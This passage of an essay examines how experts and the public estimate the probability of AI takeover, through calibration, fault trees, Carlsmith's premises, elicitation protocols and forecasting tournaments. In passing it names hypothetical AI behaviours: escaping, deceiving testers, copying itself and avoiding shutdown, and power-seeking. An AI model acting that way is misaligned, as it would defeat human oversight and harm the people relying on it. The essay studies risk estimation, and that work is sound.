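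Alpert and Raiffa then tried training a new group. They scored the group's answers, explained calibration at length and gave the group new questions. The share of correct answers outside people's ranges fell from 34 to 19 per cent. This is a large improvement from one round of feedback, but the share was still almost ten times what it should have been.

The form of the question matters too. People asked for a best guess and then a range tend to start from the guess and adjust too little. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend asking for the extremes first. They also cite two studies in which people were less overconfident when they estimated the probability of a given value than when they estimated the value for a given probability. So it is probably better to ask the engineer how likely AI systems are to do most of her job by 2030 than to ask by what year she is 90 per cent sure they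 will.

Imaginary bets can reveal estimates that a person doesn't quite believe. Suppose the engineer says there is an even chance that some laboratory will report a model copying itself to outside computers before 2030. If she believes this, she should be equally happy to win 1,000 dollars if it happens or 1,000 dollars if it doesn't. In Montibeller and von Winterfeldt's experience, most experts strongly prefer one side of such a bet and are then easily persuaded to change their estimate. The method works less well for AI takeover, because nobody expects to collect winnings after one.

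The engineer could practise forecasting with questions about AI whose answers will soon be known. This would teach her how far to trust her confidence about next year's models. It wouldn't necessarily make her well calibrated about AI takeover, because she could learn to predict test scores without learning anything about how a much more capable system would behave.

### Starting from base rates

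A *base rate* is how often something happens in a group of similar cases. Starting with one protects people from giving too much weight to the details of the case in front of them. Psychology students in a study by Roger Buehler and colleagues took 55 days on average to finish their theses, 22 days longer than they had expected and a week longer than their worst-case predictions. The students were presumably thinking about their own plans, and might have made better predictions by asking how long the previous year's students took.

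It is hard to choose which group of past cases should supply the base rate for AI takeover. Thousands of new technologies have arrived without wiping out humanity, which suggests a tiny base rate, but few of them could make plans. A forecaster who looked instead at what happened to other species when a more intelligent one appeared might start with a much higher estimate.

The choice of starting probability can outweigh all the evidence considered afterwards. Suppose two people agree that the evidence about modern AI is five times as likely if a takeover is coming as if it is not. One starts from a chance of 1 in 1,000 and the other from 1 in 10. By Bayes' rule, the first should end at about 0.5 per cent and the second at about 36 per cent. The procedure is sound, but it leaves them disagreeing about the starting probability, on which neither has much data. Starting probabilities are easier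 to estimate for structural harms, because historians can count how often automation eliminated most jobs in a trade or an elected government dismantled its own courts.

### Fault trees and the missing branch

*Decomposition* means dividing a hard question into easier ones and combining the answers. Engineers often do this with a *fault tree*, which starts from a failure and branches into the ways it could happen, then into the causes of each. If the failure requires two events together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If either event is enough, the analyst adds their probabilities and subtracts the probability that both occur.

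People can misjudge probabilities when a fault tree leaves out possible causes. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start, such as a flat battery or a fault in the fuel system, with a last branch for all other problems. Some people saw a version with several main branches removed. They should have added the probability of the missing branches to the last one, but they gave it far too little and spread the rest over the branches they could see. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

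Suppose a fault tree shows ways humans could lose control of AI, and every branch involves a machine carrying out a plan, such as escaping, deceiving its testers or taking over an army. A gradual handover of power to obedient systems would fall under "other", and readers would probably give it very little weight. If our instincts bring plotters to mind first, a fault tree could make that tendency look like the result of engineering analysis.

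Omitting branches can make a total too low. The remedy is to search for missing ones, but people can overdo this, because adding branches can inflate the total through the unpacking effect. Jeff Kaufman, a programmer, once estimated the chance that *cryonics*, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, would work. He included a category for unforeseen problems at so many stages that these categories alone gave a 75 per cent chance of failure, as he recalls in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

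### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known decomposition of takeover risk is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which gives a probability to each of six premises, assuming that the earlier ones are true. All six concern the period up to 2070. The last column of the table gives estimates by *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, whom the company Good Judgment asked to review the report. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives their final figures from May 2023.

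| Premise | Carlsmith | Carlsmith's running product | Super-forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% |
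| Some systems in use seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Carlsmith therefore arrived at about 5 per cent, and by May 2022 had raised this to more than 10 per cent. Neither figure is precise. Low but defensible numbers for each premise gave about 1 per cent, and high ones gave about 40 per cent. Carlsmith also reported that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood and whatever considerations were on his mind, which shows availability affecting someone who was trying hard to be careful.

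The table is more useful for finding out where people disagree. The superforecasters were twice as confident as Carlsmith that the first three premises would all hold. But they thought it much less likely that power-seeking systems would do enormous damage, and less likely still that the damage would grow into a permanent loss of control. Two people who compared only their final estimates of 5 per cent and 1 per cent could have argued at length about whether AI will ever be that capable, when they mostly disagreed about whether people would stop it in time.

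The sixth premise is that a permanent, unintended loss of human power would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith thought this almost certain, while the superforecasters gave it a 40 per cent probability. Calibration practice would not settle the disagreement, because it is partly about values.

### Does multiplying make risks look too small?

In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president, and gave him about a 50 per cent chance of passing each. Multiplying these gives about a 2 per cent chance of winning the nomination. Yudkowsky points out in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that after Trump had passed four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave 74 per cent.

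Yudkowsky thinks estimates that multiply the probabilities of successive stages go wrong in three ways. People fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the early stages had happened. If Trump won a string of primaries, for example, Silver must have misjudged the voters. People also forget other routes to the same outcome. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so the answer shrinks with every stage they add. If an argument has ten steps, each 99 per cent likely given the ones before, its conclusion is about 90 per cent likely. Someone who gives each step only 90 per cent, thinking it arrogant to go higher, will arrive at about 35 per cent.

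Readers who know about overconfidence may be especially likely to make the last mistake. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki entry based on Yudkowsky's post, adds that such an argument may sound more persuasive to people who have learned about the conjunction fallacy. They know that each extra condition makes a story less likely, so they don't ask whether the conditions were necessary.

Kaufman, whose cryonics estimate Yudkowsky had cited as a terrible example, agrees that these mistakes happen but defends the method. Each of his probabilities was already conditional on the earlier steps going well, and he could think of no other plausible route to being revived. He had also wanted cryonics to work, so he wasn't looking for reasons to say no. He notes that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who get through each step, and that this works much better than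 guessing the total. But businesses can measure each step, and nobody can do that for an AI takeover.

Multiplying probabilities can also exaggerate a risk. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt mention risk assessments in which analysts deliberately choose a cautious figure at every step. If an analyst doubles each of five probabilities, the product is 32 times too high. Whether the final estimate is too low or too high therefore depends on whether people tend to underestimate or overestimate the probability at each step.

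Carlsmith anticipated most of these objections. He warned that his figure was a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false, and that he might have raised it by a percentage point or two to cover such cases. He also restated the argument with three premises, which gives 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, or about 5 per cent, and as a 95 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. These restatements are a weak check, as he more or less admits, because he was already used to the six premises and tried to keep his numbers consistent. A proper test would give the six-premise version to one group and the three-premise version to another, using people who had seen neither.

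The superforecasters put the chance that all six premises are true at 1 per cent, but multiplying their median answers for the individual premises gives only about 0.2 per cent. We would expect this gap if the objection were right, but it can also arise when the median answer to each question comes from a different person, so it doesn't show that anyone multiplied badly.

Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he agrees that the risk is at least 5 per cent but calls that number much too low. He thinks the argument is backwards, because many things must go right for us to survive. Anyone who instead multiplies the probabilities of the steps to safety will be just as tempted to give each step a middling probability, and will end up with a chance of survival that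 is too small. It seems sensible to do the calculation both ways, and to distrust both answers if they are far apart.

### Stories that show more harms

Stories can make one outcome seem too likely, as films about AI takeover may do, but they can also remind people of outcomes they had overlooked. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 people to describe the possible benefits and harms of a health product, such as an app that monitors stress. One group did this straight away. Another first read short AI-generated stories in which such a product helped or harmed someone. A third also discussed the stories with chatbots playing experts.

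The researchers sorted the answers into 17 kinds of harm. In the group without stories, 79 per cent of the answers fell into just three kinds: damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and invasion of privacy. To measure variety, they used *Shannon entropy*,

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + … + *p*₁₇ log₂ *p*₁₇),

where each *p* is the share of answers naming one kind of harm. It is zero if everyone names the same kind and about 4.1 if all 17 are equally common. It was 2.33 without stories, 2.93 with stories and 3.70 with stories and discussion. Raising 2 to the power of each figure makes them easier to compare. The answers were as varied as if people had spread them evenly over 5, 8 and 13 kinds of harm.

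Only the group that had the discussion named cultural harms and political or civic harms. These are close to the diffuse harms that an instinct for spotting enemies would miss, so discussion may be a way to find the missing branches of a fault tree. But the study had only 45 participants, most with technical backgrounds, and the two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately. The study also didn't measure how likely participants thought the harms were. A participant who names 13 kinds of harm instead of 5 may take some far-fetched ones too seriously.

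### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how an audience's estimates of AI risk changed after a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. In surveys before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

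Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most people gave the same answer twice, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. People who had known less about the subject changed their estimates more.

| Prior familiarity | People | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
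| Expert, by their own description | 10 | −4 |

People's average confidence also rose, from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and gained clarity.

That may be so, but changing people's minds does not necessarily debias them. Calling it debiasing requires knowing that the newcomers' estimates had been too low, or that something irrelevant had been holding them down. If Soares gave them good arguments they had not heard before, they were right to change their estimates. If he was just a compelling speaker, or if people felt awkward about giving a low number after his talk, the event distorted their answers. Confidence would rise in either case. The experts' small drop does not settle which happened, since only two of the ten changed their answers.

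A second event could help to separate these explanations. An equally good speaker would argue that takeover is unlikely, and Kestin would press that speaker just as hard. If newcomers' estimates then fell by 12 points, their answers would depend mostly on whom they had heard last. If the estimates rose, or fell by much less, the arguments themselves probably mattered more. It would also help to ask everyone again a month later, without the speaker present.

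### Using bias only against opponents

Learning about bias gives people new ways to reject what they don't want to believe. Yudkowsky describes experiments in which Charles Taber and Milton Lodge gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. Students spent more effort attacking arguments they disliked, and a balanced set of arguments left them further apart than before. Politically knowledgeable students were more prone to this because they had more counterarguments to draw on.

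Both sides of the AI debate can dismiss the other's view as bias. Someone who finds takeover absurd can attribute the fear of it to films, the conjunction fallacy and an instinct for predators. Someone who expects a takeover can attribute other people's calm to the illusion of control, optimism bias and never having seen a disaster of that size. Each may be right about the other. Some readers of Yudkowsky's post on multiplying raised a similar problem with his own term, complaining that calling the method a fallacy lets critics dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it.

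Yudkowsky advises looking for factual errors first and asks, "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" This goes a little too far, because nobody can yet check many of the claims about AI takeover, which leaves the source of an estimate as one of the few things to examine. But he is surely right that the examination has to cover both sides. Someone who halves her estimate of the chance of takeover because films may have inflated it should also ask how much to raise it because she has never lived through anything like it.

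## Methods for eliciting and testing the judgments of many experts

An engineer may correct her own estimate for the influence of films, habit and wishful thinking, but it is still one person's opinion. When governments need a probability for something rare, such as a reactor accident, they often use *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for obtaining and combining the judgments of many specialists. Combining judgments cancels errors that differ from one expert to the next, but not errors that all the experts share, which an evolved intuition could easily produce. A good method would therefore test the experts as well as average their judgments.

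### Delphi and IDEA

Saeri and colleagues ranked 24 AI risks using the *Delphi method*, an anonymous procedure that researchers at the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War. After each round, the experts see one another's answers and reasons and can revise their own. The organisers stop when the answers settle or the planned rounds are over, then report an average and the remaining spread. Because nobody knows who said what, a junior researcher can contradict a famous professor. Saeri and colleagues add that seeing one another's reasons removes disagreements that arose only because experts had read a question differently.

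Rowe and Wright's 1999 review found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of individual answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. So the method reduces error on questions with known answers, though many of those studies used students and general-knowledge questions. For AI risk, it can't show whether experts agree because of a shared insight or a shared bias. Saeri and colleagues call their figures summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and say that slightly different definitions of severity could have moved some risks above or below 10 per cent.

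The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds discussion among the experts. Each expert first studies the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, in that order to limit anchoring. For a quantity, she also says how confident she is that her range contains the true value. The group then sees all the estimates and discusses the differences with a facilitator, who looks for ambiguous wording and missing evidence but does not push for agreement. Each expert then makes a second estimate in private, and the organisers average the second estimates.

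Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the IDEA protocol with 76 people who predicted 14 outcomes on the Great Barrier Reef. The group averages were nearly always more accurate than individuals' estimates, and discussion improved the estimates further. Again, the researchers could measure accuracy only because the outcomes eventually became known.

### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA usually give every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by their performance on *seed questions*, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts do not. His *classical model* has four steps:

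1. The analyst writes seed questions from the experts' own field, such as how many tremors a volcano produced in a certain month.
2. For each one, the expert gives three numbers. She thinks the truth has a 5 per cent chance of being below the first, a 50 per cent chance of being below the second and a 95 per cent chance of being below the third.
3. The analyst scores her calibration and her *information*, which is higher the narrower her ranges are.
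4. The expert's weight is her calibration multiplied by her information, divided by the total for all the experts. Analysts often give no weight to anyone whose calibration is very poor.

The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bands, which should catch 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true values. The calibration score starts from the mismatch

*D* = 2*N* × (*s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + … + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)),

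where *N* is the number of seed questions, each *s* is the share of true values that fell in a band, and each *p* is the share that should have. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, which statisticians approximate with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose three volcanologists each answer 20 seed questions. A perfectly calibrated expert would have 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true values in the four bands. Anna, one of the three, has 2, 8, 9 and 1. Her mismatch is therefore 40 × (0.10 ln 2 + 0.40 ln 0.889), or about 0.89, which gives a calibration score of 0.83.

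| Expert | True values in each band | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.83 | 80% |
| Ben | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.21 | 20% |
| Carla | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 3 | 0.0004 | under 0.1% |

If the three experts put the chance of an eruption next year at 2, 10 and 30 per cent, a plain average gives 14 per cent and the weighted average gives about 3.6 per cent. Carla's estimate of 30 per cent gets little weight because half the true values fell outside the ranges she was 90 per cent sure contained them.

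In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke checked 33 studies that had used the model. They calculated weights from 80 per cent of each study's seed questions and tested the combined judgment on the rest. Weighting by performance scored better than equal weighting in 26 of the 33. The score multiplies calibration by information, which measures precision, and the weighted judgments scored higher because they were much more precise, even though they were somewhat less well calibrated. Performance weighting is therefore a good choice for someone who needs a usable number but a poor one if the main worry is overconfidence.

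The decision analyst Robert Clemen had found no clear advantage in an earlier test that left out one seed question at a time. Cooke objected that such a test is biased against the model. Leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises her weight, and the test then uses that higher weight to predict the answer to the same question.

Of these three methods, only Cooke's has a built-in check on whether experts are overconfident. The check is informative only if experts who do well on the seed questions also do well on the real question.

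### No known answers about takeover

An analyst could test AI researchers by asking how many chips a company bought last year, or which tests a model will pass by June, but good answers would probably not identify the people to trust about AI takeover. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) mentions that nuclear regulators have used elicitation successfully, but names the lack of historical precedents as a major difficulty for AI. Nuclear engineers, by contrast, have decades of records of failed pumps and valves.

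Many superforecasters earned their reputation in the Good Judgment Project, which won a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports that the project's best methods of combining forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent in 86.2 per cent of daily forecasts. But according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the questions generally looked less than a year ahead, and the organisers chose ones where a reasonable answer lay between 10 and 90 per cent. The question of extinction by 2100 looks much further ahead, and most superforecasters put the probability far below that range.

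Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risks, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find. They were looking for a way to adapt tournaments to questions that nobody can score in time. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, had led the Good Judgment Project with Barbara Mellers.

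### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate or existential risk in general. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the four stages in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024):

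1. Everyone made forecasts privately and explained them.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with superforecasters, and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, whose members tried to persuade one another and revised again.
4. Each team saw what other teams had predicted and made final changes.

Participants voted on which teammates had given the most useful explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so they used *reciprocal scoring* for distant dates. Forecasters gave their own estimate and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the closest predictions scored highest.

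Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives each group's median forecasts. "Catastrophe" means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and "extinction" includes any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors.

| AI causes… | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
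| Extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

These are estimates of deaths, not of takeover. A system that seized control and left people alive would not count, nor would a gradual loss of human influence, but a terrorist's AI-designed virus might. Several sceptical teams pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI system would have little reason to hunt them down. This is a good reason to doubt that AI would cause extinction, but it has little bearing on whether AI could take over.

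Months of discussion moved the groups only a little. AI experts lowered their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 6 to 3 per cent, and superforecasters lowered theirs from 0.5 to 0.38 per cent. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times as high. Karger doubts that persuasion explains much of even this change, because news about AI safety during those months may have reassured the experts. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so some of the change may reflect who stayed.

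The two groups gave almost identical estimates, about 0.004 per cent, for the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where the geological record suggests a base rate. The experts gave higher estimates than the other group for risks with no such record.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since nobody would soon prove them wrong. Participants who thought AI very dangerous made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried the others were. That overestimate is a measured error about other people's worry, and it doesn't show that these participants were wrong about AI.

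Reciprocal scoring did not settle the matter either. In both groups, people who were better at predicting others' answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. But the superforecasters did better than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had been discussing forecasts with one another for years. Reciprocal scoring also rewards people for predicting others' answers whether those answers reflect a shared insight or a shared bias.

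Despite their tenfold disagreement, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked them to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different existential risks. These choices alone would not have shown how far apart the groups' beliefs were.

### Two per cent or one in 30 million

The institute also asked several hundred members of the public about the same risks. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2 per cent, between the estimates of the two professional groups. The researchers then showed the same people a list of low-probability events with their known odds and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

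Nothing about AI had changed, so this is a large failure of the irrelevant-cue test, although the list may also have taught people what very small probabilities look like. It is less clear which answer was distorted. People who think in whole percentages may say "2 per cent" when they mean "hardly any chance", but the list could also have pushed their answers too low. When the researchers removed its smallest probabilities, several people chose whatever was now the smallest. They seem to have meant that the risk was tiny, without having a particular number in mind.

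An anecdote in Rodriguez and Harris suggests that officials do this too. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an interviewer that she was optimistic about the risk of AI causing extinction, then put the chance at perhaps 15 per cent. She would have looked more frightened than the tournament's AI experts if a survey had recorded only that number.

At the time of the interview, the institute had not yet repeated the test with experts or superforecasters. The format would probably affect these groups less because they are more used to small probabilities. But even a hundredth of the public's shift would be far larger than the changes that four months of argument produced.

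### Which forecasters were right so far

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than the public. The typical superforecaster or expert did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, which supports combining judgments.

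Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. On four measures, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and experts 24.6 per cent. One of the four was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3 per cent, and experts 8.6 per cent. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

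The superforecasters expected AI to progress too slowly, but this explains only part of their low estimates of extinction and does not show that those estimates are wrong. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters who had put extinction by 2100 at about 0.2 per cent raised this to 1 per cent on the assumption that AI could fully replace human labour by 2070. AI experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent on the same assumption. The groups would therefore still have disagreed if both had foreseen the pace of progress, because they also disagreed about how dangerous advanced AI would be.

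Across participants, accuracy on the 38 questions had no significant correlation with estimates of long-term risk. Weighting forecasters by accuracy, as Cooke proposed, would therefore leave the combined estimate of AI extinction risk roughly unchanged. Such weighting can remove a bias only when the biased people also do worse on the questions with known answers.

### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers thought the tournament's participants had not argued enough. In April and May 2023 the institute ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Open Philanthropy paid for the project and its staff recommended many of the concerned group, so the participants were not a random sample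 of either side.

The sceptics began by reading arguments for taking AI risk seriously. Over eight weeks, members of the two groups debated online and met in pairs on video calls. A moderator usually joined the calls, and participants had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse in population or economic output lasting at least a million years.

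| Median estimate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six gave political reasons, such as governments taking the danger more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had shifted some probability to an AI takeover that would not meet the definition of catastrophe. That person looks less worried about AI in the table but still feared a takeover.

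By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. The participants and researchers also proposed about 250 *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change the participants' minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

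On average, the participants expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. The reason is a rule of probability: a person's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. The sceptics gave such a finding about a 1 per cent chance and said it would raise their estimate from 0.1 to 1 per cent. If *x* is their estimate when no such finding appears, then

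0.1 = (0.01 × 1) + (0.99 × *x*),

so *x* is about 0.09. They would become ten times as worried if it happened, but were so sure it wouldn't that they expected to learn almost nothing. Still, both groups named evidence that would move them, and it was relevant evidence. That is mildly reassuring by the insensitivity test described at the start, although people do not always revise their beliefs as they say they will.

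Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They also gave similar chances of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years, including a collapse in human well-being: 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

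Sceptics also started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The concerned group put more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that the group had little choice, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it would happen. Another reader replied that such arguments are usually wrong, and that failing to convince good forecasters is a bad sign.

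The project documented a disagreement in unusual detail without showing that anyone was biased. It found no sign that vivid stories or fear of machines explained the disagreement, but it was not designed to test for either. Both groups also said they would revise their estimates if their peers did. This is reasonable, because peers may have learned something, but it would also let one group's mistake spread.

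In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of the scientists who had taken part in an adversarial collaboration reported some change of belief, 24 per cent reported none, and the rest said it was complicated.

### From test scores to probabilities

Since 2025, several teams have tried to make expert judgments about AI depend less on general impressions. They break a specific harm into steps, as in a fault tree, and ask experts how much a model with certain measured abilities would help at each step.

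*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how to elicit expert estimates for cyberattacks. Using the IDEA protocol, researchers show security experts tasks of increasing difficulty from a *benchmark*, a standard set of tests for AI. The experts estimate the chance that attackers would complete a particular step of an attack if they had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. These estimates link benchmark scores to probabilities, so analysts can update the estimate when a better model appears.

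Suppose criminals attack 100 hospitals a year, and each attack must get through three steps, with success rates of 50, 20 and 40 per cent. About four attacks a year would succeed. If experts judge that a new model would raise the first two rates to 70 and 35 per cent, their estimates imply almost ten successful attacks a year. Analysts can compare the figure of four with existing police records, and the figure of ten with the records from a year or two later.

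Because nobody has to say how dangerous AI is overall, dread or a film should have less influence on the result. This has not been shown, however, and the method introduces a new source of error because the experts have to guess how much solving a tidy test problem differs from breaking into a hospital's computer systems.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also tries replacing the experts with a language model that plays several experts, each with a detailed professional profile. This is much quicker and easy to repeat. But the simulated experts all come from one model trained on human writing, so they may share its errors and any human bias in that writing. Agreement among them would be much weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached their views separately.

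### The risks that are easiest to model

The leading examples of this work concern misuse, such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes a bioterrorism model that draws on historical studies, forecasts and expert elicitation. Misuse suits the method because people have committed such crimes before, so an analyst can list the steps in an attack, estimate how often each step succeeds without AI and find a benchmark that resembles it.

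Analysts have less to work with when they assess the risk of AI takeover. *Artificial Intelligence for Risk Analysis and the Risks of AI*, by Bier, Borgonovo and colleagues, summarises a 2025 attempt by Seth Baum, who compared the abilities an AI system would need for a takeover with those of existing language models. Such a comparison can show that current models lack a necessary ability, but it doesn't produce a probability, and researchers have to repeat it whenever a stronger model appears.

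Structural harm is even harder to fit into the method. Gradual disempowerment involves no attacker, so there is no chance of a successful attack to estimate from a benchmark score. Modelling it would require estimating how markets, governments and culture affect one another over decades. Economists and political scientists have relevant data, for example on oil-rich states, but a test of one AI model provides almost none.

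The result could be a bias unrelated to instinct. If a minister receives a careful estimate for cyberattacks and a blank for the other two, she may treat the blanks as zeros. The estimate would be easy to recall and defend, so availability would favour it. It would also concern human enemies, the kind of threat that people supposedly evolved to notice first, although analysts have probably chosen such threats because they have the data. Nobody seems to have measured whether risk models affect officials' priorities in this way. A researcher could give officials the same descriptions of three risks, add a numerical estimate for one chosen at random, and see whether they gave that risk a larger share of the budget.

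One remedy is to rate every risk on the same coarse scale. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes a proposal to place each risk in one of six bands of severity and one of nine bands of likelihood, on the grounds that precise figures make little sense for events without a history. Takeover and structural harm can then appear in the same table as cybercrime. However, dread or complacency can still sway whoever assigns the bands.

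CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* questions whether a single probability is the right kind of answer. In its example, a die has one side with a visible star and three others that may or may not have one. The *belief* that a star will come up is 1/6, counting only the known star, and its *plausibility* is 4/6, counting every side that could have one. The gap between them measures ignorance, which a single probability would hide. For AI takeover, that gap would be wide. A sceptic who says there is little direct evidence for a takeover and a worried researcher who says little rules one out could then agree on both numbers and argue about how much a government should spend on investigating the unknowns.
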